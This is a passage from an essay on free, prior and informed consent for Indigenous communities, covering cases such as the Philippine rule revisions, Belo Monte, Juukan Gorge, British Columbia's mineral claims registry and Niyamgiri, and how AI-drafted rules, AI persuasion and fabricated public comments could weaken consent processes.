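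| B | Mineral exploration, quarries, small-scale mining | Elders and leaders whose status the commission has validated |
| C | Projects that the community starts or requests | No formal decision; staff confirm that the community knows of the project |
| D | Schools, village roads, non-commercial research | No consent process; officials check documents |

Some sorting of projects is sensible, since a new clinic should not need the same procedure as an open-pit mine. But a company whose project moves from Category A to B has far fewer people to win over. In a community of 400 households, it might need the consent of eight elders instead of 201 household representatives. Category C is open to another kind of manipulation, because a company could solicit a few letters from residents and present its own project as the community's request.

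The adopted order still classifies projects into categories A, B and C. Lawyers at Ateneo de Davao University objected that a project's size, funding or commercial character may reveal little about its cultural or environmental effects. The commission had earlier let a Benguet mining company use the track for non-extractive and small-scale activities, Rappler reported. The regional office cited circumstances in the company's favour, including its one-year permit, which was renewable for another year.

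An earlier draft had an even larger gap. The Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center's *On the Draft 2025 Rules and Procedures* argued that a project like the Kaliwa Dam might not have needed consent under that draft, because a dam is not resource extraction under a concession. The April 2026 draft closed this gap, at least on paper, by putting large hydropower projects and relocation in category A.

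The new rules also shorten the process. Human Rights Watch, which obtained a copy of the revised guidelines, reported that communities have 30 days to reach consensus on a large project and seven on a small one. Under the 2012 rules they had up to two months. Licelle Pineda, an engineer who handles consent cases for the commission, said in October that communities still have about 60 days to deliberate and can say no. She may have been counting other stages too. Even 60 days would be short for the Matigsalug people. Oscar Mansabid Sarahan, a Matigsalug elder, described decisions that once took three years.

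Pineda confirmed that proponents now organise the community assemblies and prepare the work and financial plans, which used to be the commission's job, though its staff still attend and monitor. A company that picks the hall and runs the buses can influence who comes without breaking any rule. If the commission fails to act in time on a complete report, the certificate may be issued anyway. Ryan Roset, a lawyer at the Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center, calls this "consent by bureaucratic default" and warns that it could happen while complaints of fraud are unresolved.

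The commission says its teams must verify documents and protect communities from coercion, and that a signature on an attendance sheet or a free meal does not count as consent. It also says that everyone must respect a community's "no", and that it can suspend or cancel a certificate after violations. These safeguards can protect communities if staff have time to use them, but Pineda also called the commission "heavily undermanned", with some applications taking up to three years.

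### Bad rules or weak enforcement

Gamu and Soendergaard have a name for what critics see in cases like this. In *governance capture*, rules that were meant to protect a vulnerable group gradually come to serve the industry they regulate. Their account of mining runs as follows:

1. Free, prior and informed consent and environmental impact assessments gave communities a chance to stop a mine.
2. Rejecting these rules openly would have cost mining companies their reputation and perhaps some investors.
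3. Companies therefore embraced the idea of consent but, working through the World Bank, promoted a weaker version based on consultation and "broad support".
4. They added benefit agreements and the "social licence to operate", an informal claim that local people accept a project. Neither gives a community a legal power to refuse.
5. A company can now show that it has local support without risking a binding "no", so opponents often have little choice but to protest, sometimes at risk to their lives.

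This kind of capture does not require bribes. Gamu and Soendergaard borrow the term *trasformismo* from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used it for elites' habit of absorbing a threatening idea and adjusting it until it is harmless. Their account is based on fieldwork in Brazil and Peru between 2014 and 2019, with more than 120 interviews. Both countries had violent conflicts over mining despite very different mining policies, which suggests to them that national circumstances alone are not the cause.

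The rival explanation is that the rules are good but states fail to enforce them. Gamu and Soendergaard acknowledge much of the evidence for this. Governments have rarely implemented FPIC adequately, and the agencies in charge often lack staff and money. Brazil and Peru could share this weakness as easily as they share captured rules. If enforcement is the problem, the process should stop unwanted projects when everybody follows the procedure, whereas if design is the problem, it will approve them anyway.

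Hasdeo Arand and the Kaliwa Dam fit the enforcement view better. The auditors could list the defects in the Kaliwa resolution because the 2012 rules were fairly clear about what a valid resolution required. Forgery of a village resolution is also evidence that a consent rule has some force, because nobody would bother to forge one unless the law required it.

The World Bank Group's standards also don't fully fit the theory of steady capture. The International Finance Corporation's move from consultation to consent in 2012 was a step towards the stricter standard, but Gamu and Soendergaard treat the versions before and after it as much the same.

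The Philippine revision is better evidence for their view. A certificate could comply with the rules even if the company arranged the meeting, a few recognised elders agreed and the commission missed its deadline, and more honest officials would not prevent this. But the revision may have had motives other than capture. The commission had a three-year backlog, which gave it its own reasons to set deadlines and pass work to applicants, and there is no evidence that mining companies wrote the guidelines. Pineda thought the remedy for understaffing was more staff and offices.

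Weak enforcement and bad design can make each other worse. An agency without enough staff falls behind, and the government then responds to complaints about delay by reducing what the agency has to check. Money for inspectors would help against forged minutes but do little about a rule that excludes most of the community from the decision when the wrong category is applied.

### What AI makes cheaper

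AI makes it much cheaper to invent supporters, persuade real people one at a time, and run a new campaign after every refusal, though it does not make it cheaper to bribe or imprison people. It could also help a proponent work out which local leaders are likely to agree, before anyone has decided who will represent the community.

Certification is also weaker when the certifier is overworked. Suppose an office can properly check 20 consent reports before the deadline, and applicants normally submit 20. If AI tools let them submit 60, the office must check each one superficially or leave 40 unexamined. If reports are approved by default, those 40 could go through. AI could also help the office check reports, but it cannot tell from a well-written report whether the meeting took place.

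The largest experiments on persuasion suggest that a short conversation with a language model can change people's views. In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers compared how strongly these participants agreed with a position with the agreement of people who had no persuasive conversation. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little.

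Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation. A system that combined the most effective settings moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by about 26. The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims and found that about 19 percent were inaccurate overall, but for the most persuasive system the figure was about 30 percent.

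The effects on voters were smaller but still substantial. Hause Lin and colleagues, also in December 2025, had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that supported one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The model moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland it moved opposition voters by around ten points. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

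In January 2026 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported experiments with more than 2,700 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o was about as good at persuading them to believe the theory as at persuading them to doubt it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theory. A later conversation that corrected the false claims undid the effect.

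These results do not directly predict votes on a mine. A ten-point shift on a scale does not mean that ten percent of voters would switch sides, and people who have lived in a valley all their lives probably hold firmer views about it than the participants did about many of the issues. Models available at the end of 2026 may also be more persuasive than the older ones tested. Persuasion alone is not manufactured consent. A ministry that changes farmers' minds with true information has helped them decide, but one has manufactured their consent if a third of what its system told them was false, or if it let only its own side use such a system.

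### Fabricated public comments

Forging support for a rule was already easy before language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign by broadband companies had paid for more than 8.5 million comments against net neutrality, many of them from marketing firms that had copied names from old lists or falsely claimed that people had agreed. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit 7.7 million comments in support of net neutrality under made-up identities.

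The agency repealed the rule in December 2017 and maintained it had considered the substance of the comments, not their number. That is the correct approach in US rulemaking, where a comment is not a vote. The same forgeries would be far more damaging under a rule that requires, say, 60 percent of residents to agree.

Two years later Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 comments on a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received. People he asked to distinguish such comments from human ones did no better than chance. He then told the officials and withdrew the comments.

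In June 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted seven to five to reject rules that would have phased out gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that many had come through CiviClick, a campaign platform that uses AI. When agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. This establishes a problem with some comments, but not how many were false or whether they changed the result.

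### How the fakes came to light

The net-neutrality fraud was visible partly because it was crude. The data scientist Jeff Kao grouped comments by meaning and found at least 1.3 million that repeated the same sentences with some words replaced by synonyms. This method is less useful against comments written by a modern language model, which can produce a million letters with different arguments, spelling mistakes and family histories.

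Contacting the people named on comments can reveal forgery however convincing the text is. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* contacted people whose names appeared on comments about net neutrality, and 72 percent of about 2,750 respondents said they had not sent them. A much smaller sample can be enough to detect forgery. If 30 percent of the names on a petition are false, the chance that 20 randomly chosen names are all genuine is 0.7²⁰, less than one in a thousand. If only 5 percent are false, the chance is 36 percent, and a sample of about 100 names is needed to bring it below 1 percent. The method fails if people don't answer, or if the forger supplied the telephone numbers.

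Uncovering other frauds required investigators with legal powers. The attorney general obtained the marketing firms' records and could trace the payments, which analyzing the comments would not have revealed. The Kaliwa auditors compared dates and looked for witnesses. At Hasdeo Arand, villagers' complaints prompted an inquiry by an official commission, which heard from people who knew what had happened at the meetings. None of these checks depended on the proponent's own report.

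All three inquiries came too late to prevent the harm. The attorney general published her findings more than three years after the repeal, and tree felling and dam construction went ahead despite doubts about consent. The 2012 Philippine rules let the commission's regional director suspend a consent process if prohibited acts would affect the outcome. Under the April 2026 draft, a complaint would not automatically suspend the timeline, and the commission would resolve complaints about such acts separately. The company could therefore receive its certificate before the community proved that its consent was false.

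## When consent is sought and what people are told

A proponent can get worthless consent without bribery or forgery, either by making the main choices before it asks or by asking in time but leaving out the options people would have preferred. The "prior" and "informed" requirements in FPIC are meant to prevent this, but they are harder to apply when software can draft a rule in minutes or carry it out without an official.

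### Belo Monte: consultation after the decision

The Belo Monte dam on the Xingu river, in the Brazilian Amazon, can divert up to 80 percent of the river's flow away from a bend about 100 kilometres long. Juruna and Arara people fish and travel by boat along this bend. Brazil's constitution lets Congress authorise the use of rivers on Indigenous land only after hearing the affected communities. Congress authorised Belo Monte before hearing them and told the government to consult them afterwards.

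| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | Congress authorises the dam before anyone has completed the environmental studies |
| February 2010 | The environmental agency grants a preliminary licence with 40 conditions |
| April 2010 | The government auctions the contract to build and run the dam |
| April 2011 | The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asks Brazil to halt licensing until it has consulted the communities; Brazil refuses |
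| June 2011 | The environmental agency permits full construction |
| August 2012 | A federal appeal court finds the 2005 authorisation invalid and stops the work; the president of the Supreme Federal Court lifts the order two weeks later |
| November 2015 | The dam receives its operating licence |
| April 2016 | The first turbines start commercial operation |
| September 2022 | A Supreme Federal Court judge sides with the 2012 ruling |

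The government argued that the reservoir would not flood any Indigenous land, and that officials had met villagers and held public hearings before the first licence. It also argued, more convincingly, that Congress could not have consulted anyone in 2005 about effects nobody had yet studied.

At the start of a project people can still change it but know little about it, and by the time they know enough, the design may be fixed. The obvious answer is to ask them twice, first whether to study a dam on this river at all, and then whether to build the one that the studies describe. At Belo Monte the government treated the 2005 vote as settling the first question and then let the licences and contracts settle the second.

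Spending money before asking for consent can also make a sensible refusal look wasteful. Suppose a dam costs 100 to build, brings benefits of 120 and does 40 of harm to the people on the river. Building it would leave everyone together 20 worse off, so refusing makes sense. But once the builder has spent 60, finishing costs only another 40. Even if all the harm is still to come, completing the dam now yields a net gain of 40. A builder who expects resistance therefore has a reason to start building before asking.

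### A registry that approved claims automatically

In British Columbia, the problem was that no official made a decision for consultation to precede. Since the gold rushes of the nineteenth century, the province had let prospectors claim minerals on most public land by marking out the ground. In 2005 it moved this system online, where it worked as follows:

1. A person or company bought a "free miner" certificate, which cost an individual $25 a year.
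2. The free miner logged in and selected cells on a digital map of the province.
3. The free miner paid $1.75 per hectare.
4. The software checked that the cells were available and registered the claim, without an official looking at it.
5. The holder then had rights to the minerals and could begin exploring by hand. Using machinery required a permit, and only at this stage did the province consult First Nations.

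By September 2022, British Columbia's mineral claims registry had granted 123 claims in the core territory of the Ehattesaht First Nation on Vancouver Island, all without consultation (Ha-Shilth-Sa, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear case that tests UNDRIP legislation*). The Ehattesaht and the Gitxaała Nation, from the north coast, took the province to court.

The duty to consult from *Haida* applies when a government is considering an action, but under the registry nobody considered individual claims. The Yukon Court of Appeal had already dealt with a similar problem in 2012, in a case brought by the Ross River Dena Council. The official who recorded mining claims in Yukon had no power to refuse a valid application. The court held that the government could not avoid its duty by passing a law that left no room for consultation.

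British Columbia argued that registering a mineral claim did little or no harm by itself, so consultation could wait for the permit. In 2023 Justice Alan Ross of the B.C. Supreme Court disagreed. He found that claims affected places of cultural and spiritual importance and gave outsiders mineral rights that the First Nations said were theirs. He held that the province had breached its constitutional duty to consult. The Chief Gold Commissioner, who ran the registry, already had enough discretion to add a consultation step.

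Ross suspended his declarations for 18 months so that the province could design a consultation process, according to Cuthbertson, Macleod and Proudfoot, lawyers at a firm that represents Indigenous nations. He did not cancel the claims the Gitxaała Nation had challenged or stop further automatic claims in its territory. The province later restricted new claims in parts of both nations' territories, but elsewhere the registry kept running as before. Since March 2025 an official has decided on each claim after consulting the First Nations concerned, a process the province expects to take three to four months.

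The case is the closest precedent for self-executing rules because the court examined the system that produced the transactions, rather than only the individual transactions. People had set up the registry and could have consulted First Nations before switching it on. But the duty to consult came from Indigenous rights in Canada's constitution, and most people who will live under automated rules have no comparable right.

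### The appeal and the province's objection

The First Nations had also relied on the province's Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (DRIPA), which all members of the legislature supported in 2019. It requires the government, together with Indigenous peoples, to take all measures necessary to make provincial laws consistent with UNDRIP. Ross held that the act had not made UNDRIP part of the province's law and that courts could not rule on whether a law was consistent with it.

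On 5 December 2025 the B.C. Court of Appeal reversed that part of his decision by two to one. The majority held that DRIPA brings UNDRIP into provincial law immediately, as a guide to interpretation and a minimum standard for other laws, but creates no new substantive rights. According to Lawson Lundell's *UNDRIP and the Declaration Act*, the majority also distinguished between articles of UNDRIP that state binding duties, general principles, minimum standards and aspirations. The majority declared that the province's conduct in setting up the old registry was inconsistent with article 32(2), which covers projects that affect Indigenous lands.

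Article 32(2) requires states to consult in order to obtain consent, and the registry fell short because it involved no consultation. The court did not have to decide what would have followed if the Gitxaała had said no. MiningWatch Canada therefore goes a little too far in *Supreme Court of Canada Approves MiningWatch Intervention in Gitxaała Challenge* (2026) when it reads the judgment as a finding that the old rules violated a requirement for consent.

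David Eby, the premier at the time, promised within hours to amend DRIPA. He said the ruling could put courts "in the driver's seat instead of British Columbians", according to CFJC Today's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal* (2026). According to the tracking site DRIPA Facts, he proposed, among other changes, suspending for three years the provision that requires courts to interpret provincial laws consistently with UNDRIP. First Nations leaders rejected the plan, which Eby had called non-negotiable. The attempts to change the act nearly brought down his government, and in April 2026 he gave up on legislating that session. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 21 May to hear the province's appeal.

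Behind the politics, the province had a serious argument:

1. The legislature meant DRIPA to bring provincial laws into line with UNDRIP gradually, as Eby maintained, according to Lazenby (2026), in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear B.C.’s appeal*.
2. Each change involves trade-offs, for instance between a First Nation's rights, public revenue and claims that prospectors already hold.
3. Elected governments can negotiate these trade-offs with First Nations and answer to voters for them.
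4. Courts can rule only on the laws that someone happens to challenge, so lawsuits would decide which laws the province changes first.
5. Courts should therefore leave the work to governments.

Justice Riley, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, took a similar view. He agreed with the majority about UNDRIP's status in provincial law but thought DRIPA gave the job of reform to the government and the legislature.

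The majority partly accepted the first point, since it described full implementation as a long process. It issued only a declaration, about a registry the province had already replaced, and did not rewrite the mining act. The Gitxaała leadership replied that the case would determine whether the province's commitments were enforceable or "merely political promises", according to National Magazine's *Supreme Court to hear appeal on UNDRIP’s reach in domestic law*. The province seems right that elected politicians should have some control over the pace of reform. But if no court may identify an inconsistency, the government that promised to fix its laws alone decides whether it has done so.

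Mining companies have a separate concern. Disipio, Fenton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supreme Court to Hear Landmark Case Involving Mineral Rights and Licensing Regimes* that the case raises questions about whether claim staking can continue and how secure early claims are. A prospector who has to reveal where she expects to find copper before she holds a claim could lose the site to a rival. This is a good reason to reserve the ground for the first applicant during consultation, but it doesn't justify granting the claim immediately.

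The Supreme Court of Canada may never settle the argument. Lawyers filed notices of appearance in late November 2026 (Supreme Court of Canada docket), but by then the province had a new government. Repealing DRIPA had been the B.C. Conservatives' top campaign priority (Global News, *B.C. government asks Canada Supreme Court to adjourn DRIPA case*, 2026). On 2 December the new attorney general, Caroline Elliott, asked the court to postpone the hearing until after the legislature's spring 2027 session (Joveski, *B.C. seeks pause in Supreme Court case*, 2026). She expects repeal to make nearly all of the appeal moot.

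Elliott also says repeal would not change the province's constitutional obligations, according to FVN's *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off* (2026). If so, the province would still have to consult before granting a mineral claim, but DRIPA would no longer require its laws to aim at consent. Repeal would itself be a legislative measure that affects Indigenous peoples, so under article 19 of UNDRIP the government should seek their consent before passing it.

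### Juukan Gorge: one option out of four

On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto destroyed one rock shelter and damaged another at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia while expanding an iron ore mine. The site held evidence of human use going back about 46,000 years. The Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people (PKKP), its traditional owners, regard the gorge as sacred. Rio Tinto had mining agreements with them and permission granted by a minister in December 2013, so the blast was legal.

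That August, Rio Tinto told a parliamentary inquiry that it had considered four designs for the pit, three of which would have avoided the shelters. It had told the PKKP only about the fourth, which it chose to reach about eight million tonnes of additional high-grade ore, worth roughly A$135 million.

As far as the PKKP knew, then, the expansion would destroy the shelters, and they could save them only by opposing a company they had agreed to work with. If they had seen all four designs, they could have accepted the mine and refused the one design that would destroy the site. They would also have known how much sparing it would cost Rio Tinto, which would have helped them negotiate. In the terms of the voting models, Rio Tinto controlled the agenda. It did not need to lie about the design it presented as long as the PKKP did not know about the other three.

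The company also learned more about the site after it received permission. According to de Villiers's *Free, Prior, and Informed Consent in Indigenous Rights* (2025), the archaeologist Michael Slack reported to Rio Tinto in 2014 that one shelter contained artefacts "of the highest archaeological significance in Australia". Excavators working with the PKKP recovered about 7,000 objects. Nobody sent the new findings to the minister, who had no power to withdraw the approval.

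Rio Tinto blamed poor internal communication for its failure to reconsider. That may explain why nobody stopped the blast in 2020, which the company also failed to tell the PKKP about in the days beforehand. It does not explain why, years earlier, the PKKP had heard about only one of the four designs.

De Villiers also mentions that the PKKP had to approve a contract of about 740 pages. They reportedly received plain-English summaries only shortly before the meeting. A company can therefore disclose a great deal and still leave people uninformed. A single page with a map of the four pits would probably have helped the PKKP more than the contract did.

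### Assessments that communities run themselves

The PKKP depended on Rio Tinto to tell them what the other options were. Two First Nations in British Columbia avoided this by carrying out their own assessments.

The Squamish Nation ran its own review of Woodfibre LNG, a plan to export liquefied natural gas from the site of an old pulp mill on Howe Sound, north of Vancouver. In 2014 the company agreed to take part in the review and pay for it, while the Nation chose its own consultants. In October 2015 the Squamish council approved the project with 25 conditions for the terminal company, the company building the gas pipeline to it, and the province. One condition gave the Nation a say in how the plant would be cooled. The terminal company had planned to use seawater. The Nation was worried about herring and other marine life, so it chose air cooling, and the company adopted it.

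The PKKP never heard about alternatives like this. The Squamish Nation found this one because its own experts could ask whether the plant needed seawater. Members still disagreed about the project, and in 2018 the council approved the final benefit agreements by eight votes to six.

The Stk'emlúpsemc te Secwépemc Nation reviewed Ajax, an open-pit copper and gold mine that the Polish company KGHM wanted to build near Kamloops. The mine would have damaged Pípsell, an area around a lake that features in one of the Nation's creation stories. The Nation set up a panel of 46 people, including council members, elders, young people and family representatives. In March 2017, after hearings and a review of the evidence, the Nation refused consent. The provincial government rejected the mine that December, and the federal government did so in June 2018. The refusal was one of several reasons, since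 both governments had found serious environmental effects and the Kamloops city council also opposed the mine.

The company paid for the Squamish review, and a consultant who hopes for more work from gas companies may go easy on one. But the company had to give up its preferred cooling system because of the review, which suggests that a proponent can fund an honest assessment if the community hires the experts and can publish their findings. Public money is safer. Canada's federal assessment agency offered grants to Indigenous groups that took part in the Ajax review, so they did not have to rely entirely on KGHM. Such grants rarely cover a full independent assessment, though, and a community often has to find the rest of the money itself.

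Community-run assessments won't work equally well everywhere. Both nations were well organised, with experienced leaders and access to lawyers in nearby cities. A village of 300 people might have the right to run its own review but nobody with the time to manage it. Still, one review ended in a yes with conditions and the other in a no, so the method doesn't seem to predetermine the result.

### When to ask about an AI-drafted rule

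A dam spends years as a concept, which gives people time to influence its design. An AI-drafted rule may have almost no such stage. An official can turn a page of instructions into a complete regulation within hours, including definitions, thresholds and exceptions, so everyone else comments on a finished text.

An authority may make much of the decision when it writes the AI's instructions. Suppose the irrigation authority tells a model to write a rule for dry years that keeps total farm income within 5 percent of last year's and never reduces the town's supply. Every draft that follows these instructions will put the whole shortage on the farmers, and total income could stay within the limit even if several small farms failed. Farmers who saw only the drafts might argue for months about watering schedules without learning that the town's share was never open to discussion. For AI-drafted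 rules, "prior" consent should therefore mean consent sought before the authority settles the instructions.

People could discuss a page of goals in one meeting, but they could not give informed consent to a rule until they knew what it would do. The drafter would have to come back with the text of the rule and ask again, as a developer would with the plans for a dam.

If software will apply the rule, people must also give their answer before the software starts. The mineral claims show why later consultation on individual cases can't replace this. Each claim was small, and by the time the province consulted anyone, the rights belonged to someone else. Ross's 18-month suspension would also cause more problems with a busier system. In 18 months, a system that decided 200 benefit applications a day would make about 110,000 more decisions, and a court might hesitate to reopen them all.

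AI-drafted rules have one advantage over dams, because a drafter can test a rule without harming anyone, while testing a dam would mean flooding a valley. The irrigation authority could run its rule on the last ten years of rainfall and show each farmer how much water their farm would have received. The test would not predict everything, since farmers would plant differently under a new rule, but they would be reasonably well informed before it took effect.

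### What the drafter should disclose

The Juukan Gorge case suggests that people need to see the options the drafter rejected as well as the one it recommends. For a rule written with AI, they also need to know how the text was produced.

| What the drafter discloses | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The instructions and the documents that officials gave the model | Which outcomes officials excluded before drafting began |
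| The serious alternatives, with the reasons for rejecting them | Whether another version would avoid the worst harm, and at what cost to the proponent |
| The changes that officials made to the model's draft | Which choices officials made themselves |
| The results of trials on past cases | Who would have gained or lost under the rule |

Rio Tinto had four designs, but an AI system can generate thousands, and publishing them all would repeat the problem of the 740-page contract. It would be more useful to require the drafter to show, for each serious harm the community identifies, the least costly version it can find that avoids the harm, and to state its cost. At Juukan Gorge, Rio Tinto would have had to show one of its three other pit designs and state a cost of up to A$135 million.

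A drafter could still choose weak alternatives to make its preferred one look good. The community should therefore be able to request its own versions, such as a rule under which the town shares the shortage equally. Each extra version takes a lawyer days to draft but may take AI only minutes, so a ministry would struggle to argue that looking for another option is too expensive.

Officials may object that they need to explore bad ideas in private. If every prompt became public, they might stop asking a model difficult questions, or work out the sensitive parts by phone. This is a fair reason to protect early brainstorming, but a weaker one for withholding the instructions behind the text that people are asked to accept. Those instructions also have to be kept long enough for someone to read them, which the US Department of Transportation's seven-day deletion rule makes doubtful.

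Even complete instructions would not fully explain a draft. Two models can write different rules from the same instructions, and a model's explanation of why it chose a threshold may be inaccurate. Changing one instruction, running the model several times and comparing the results would be more reliable. If the farmers' share rises whenever the instruction to protect the town's supply is removed, the farmers know which instruction to contest.

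To do this, they would need help from someone who does not work for the drafter. A second AI system could read a long regulation overnight and point out its effects on small farms, which might help the village of 300 people with no lawyer a lot. But it would be a poor adviser if the ministry wrote its instructions or could read the villagers' questions, which might reveal what the villagers would settle for. If it were the same model that wrote the draft, it might also repeat the draft's mistakes. The Squamish arrangement would suit this situation. The ministry could pay for an adviser, human or AI, and the community would choose it, instruct it and keep the conversations private.

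### Time to decide

Faster drafting saves the drafter time, but it doesn't help people consult their relatives, hear from members who live elsewhere or settle a disagreement. It can also make more work for others, as lawyers in the US House's drafting office have reportedly found with AI-written bills. Communities have far fewer people to do the extra work.

Suppose a village assembly meets once a month and usually needs three meetings to decide on a rule, so it can decide on four rules a year. It could keep up if a ministry sent it three proposals a year. If AI lets the ministry send one every two weeks, the assembly receives 26 a year and still has 22 undecided at the end of the year. If silence counted as agreement, all 22 would take effect without the assembly having decided on them.

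AI summaries could shorten the reading, and perhaps the village would then need only two meetings for each rule, but 20 rules would still be undecided. Splitting the work among committees would help more, but each committee would need the village's authority to decide, and the same few active members might sit on all of them.

The simplest protection is to let proposals wait. The deliberation period would begin once people have the full disclosure and access to their adviser, and the ministry could not have more proposals pending than the village has agreed to consider at once. The ministry would then have to choose which of its 26 drafts matter most. A village that needs a flood rule before the rainy season could lose homes while it deliberates, but it can consider that proposal first, and few of the other 25 are likely to be as urgent.

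## Refusals, agreements and consent over time

A community that has had enough time and information may still say no. Most of the systematic evidence on what happens next comes from two bodies of research on Latin America. In one, communities organise their own votes on mining and refuse it, while in the other, governments consult communities and the project usually goes ahead.

### Votes that communities called

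Walter and Urkidi (2017), in *Community mining consultations in Latin America (2002-2012)*, looked for every vote by local people on whether they wanted large-scale metal mining, excluding those organised by a national government or company. They found 68, of which 57 were in Guatemala and the rest in Peru, Argentina, Colombia and Ecuador. About 700,000 people took part, and all 68 votes went against mining.

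The first vote was in Tambogrande, a Peruvian farming district where a Canadian company wanted to mine gold from under the town. In 2001 a hooded gunman shot dead a local leader of the opposition to the mine. Activists and the mayor feared more violence and agreed to hold a vote to settle the matter peacefully. The municipality passed an ordinance establishing the vote, with registered voters and secret ballots as in an ordinary election. Activist networks, the church and documentary films then spread the idea.

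| Vote | Turnout | Against mining | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tambogrande, Peru, 2002 | 69% | 94% | The government did not recognise the vote, but the company later lost its licence on administrative grounds |
| Esquel, Argentina, 2003 | 75% | 81% | Work stopped and the province banned open-pit mining |
| Sipakapa, Guatemala, 2005 | 45% | 96% | The mine operated anyway |
| Río Blanco, Peru, 2007 | 50–71% by district | 95% | The government called the vote illegal, but the project halted |
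| Tía María, Peru, 2009 | 43–53% where known | 90–98% by district | The ministry suspended the project after strikes in which three people died |
| Loncopué, Argentina, 2012 | 72% | 82% | The provincial government challenged the vote in court |

Several of these projects stopped, but probably not because of the votes alone. At Tía María the government ignored the result and changed course only after the strikes and a UN review that found serious deficiencies in the environmental study. At Kañaris, also in Peru, the company stopped exploring a few months after losing a vote and blamed low copper prices. Southern Copper has since revived Tía María and was building the mine by 2025.

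Courts disagreed about whether the votes were legally binding. Guatemala's Constitutional Court ruled in 2007 that the Sipakapa vote was valid but not binding, because mining was a matter of national interest. In 2013 the same court treated a vote in Mataquescuintla as binding on the municipal government. In Colombia, a Constitutional Court ruling led to the suspension of a copper and gold project that Indigenous and Afro-descendant communities had rejected. Their successful refusal did not make them safe, as the army bombed the area the following January.

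Timing seems to have mattered more than the size of the majority. Most of the Guatemalan votes concerned exploration licences, not mines that were about to open. From 2008 until 2013, Guatemala granted no new licences to extract metals, and two presidents declared moratoriums because of the conflicts and the votes. Walter and Urkidi note that only very advanced projects went ahead after a "no". A company that has only drilled a few holes loses less money by leaving than one that has built a processing plant.

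### How strong the opposition was

Communities tend to call a vote where opposition is already strong, because organising one takes months of work and someone has to want the result enough to do it. The 68 votes are therefore poor evidence that Latin Americans in general reject mining. They are better evidence of opinion in the places that voted, although supporters of a mine may have stayed at home. Before the Ecuadorian vote, someone distributed leaflets urging people not to take part.

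Turnout limits how much absent voters could have changed these results. In Tambogrande, 94 percent voted "no" on a 69 percent turnout. That is about 65 percent of all eligible voters, so the mine would have lost even if every absent voter had supported it. The same is true of Esquel and Loncopué. It isn't true of Sipakapa, where about 43 percent of registered voters voted "no" after a campaign against the vote that included flyers saying it would not take place.

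People can also vote "no" without objecting to mining itself. In several of these conflicts, voters distrusted the company and the officials who were supposed to check its claims. Some researchers suspect that local politicians use environmental conflicts to get a larger share of mining revenue. Walter and Urkidi doubt that this explains many of the votes, because people regard the result as irreversible, which makes a vote a risky bargaining tactic. They offer this as a hypothesis that needs more research.

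### Consultations that governments ran

Under ILO Convention 169, governments consult Indigenous peoples about mines and oil wells through an official procedure usually called prior consultation. Zaremberg and Wong (2018), in *Participation on the Edge*, compared mining and hydrocarbon projects in Bolivia, Peru and Mexico, some with prior consultation and some without. They considered three possible results: preventing industrial extraction on Indigenous land, sharing its economic benefits, and reducing state repression. In many cases communities did not get all three. In a book on the same countries, Torres Wong, one of the two researchers, argues that social mobilisation is more effective than prior consultation at preventing extraction. The Colombian figures are consistent with this, since most of the projects that Indigenous peoples opposed there seem to have gone ahead in some form.

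The projects that get official consultations are also a biased sample. *Prior Consultation in Latin American Extractives* (2024) reports that states have withheld consultation especially where they expected Indigenous peoples to oppose a project. It examines one such conflict each in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru. In Colombia's Putumayo region, the interior ministry drew a narrow "area of direct influence" around an oil project and counted only formally recognised communal land as Indigenous. The two areas did not overlap on its map, so it concluded that there was nobody to consult. Courts sided with the communities in two of the three conflicts, but only after the projects had done substantial harm.

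Suppose 100 communities each face a proposed mine, and 60 would accept it while 40 would refuse. The government consults 50 of the willing communities and 5 of the unwilling ones, so 91 percent of its consultations end in agreement. Activists organise votes in 20 of the other unwilling communities, and all 20 reject the mine. Both sets of results are accurate, but neither is close to the 60 percent of all communities that would accept a mine.

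The best evidence would come from a government that consulted everyone affected by a random sample of projects and could not proceed after a refusal. No country has tried this. The closest cases are those in which a court orders a reluctant government to consult the people affected.

The Guatemalan government had denied that the Escobal silver mine affected any Indigenous people. The courts suspended the mine in 2017 and later ordered a consultation with the Xinka, who live in the area. The Xinka refused consent in May 2025, and the mine was still closed at the end of that year. So a refusal in an official consultation can be effective, at least while a court keeps the project stopped.

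### Niyamgiri: a refusal that held

The Dongria Kondh, a people of about 8,000, live on the slopes of the Niyamgiri hills in the Indian state of Odisha and worship the hills' deity, Niyam Raja. Vedanta, then a London-listed mining company, built an alumina refinery below the hills. It expected to supply the refinery with bauxite that the state-owned Orissa Mining Corporation would dig from the summit.

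India's environment ministry refused forest clearance for the mine in August 2010, after an expert committee reported violations of the villagers' forest rights. The mining corporation went to court. In April 2013 the Supreme Court ordered village assemblies to decide whether the mine would infringe their religious, cultural and land rights, and told the ministry to take the assemblies' decisions into account. A judge attended each meeting as an observer.

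The Odisha government chose twelve villages, although campaigners counted more than a hundred in the hills. That July and August, all twelve assemblies rejected the mine. The ministry refused clearance again in January 2014.

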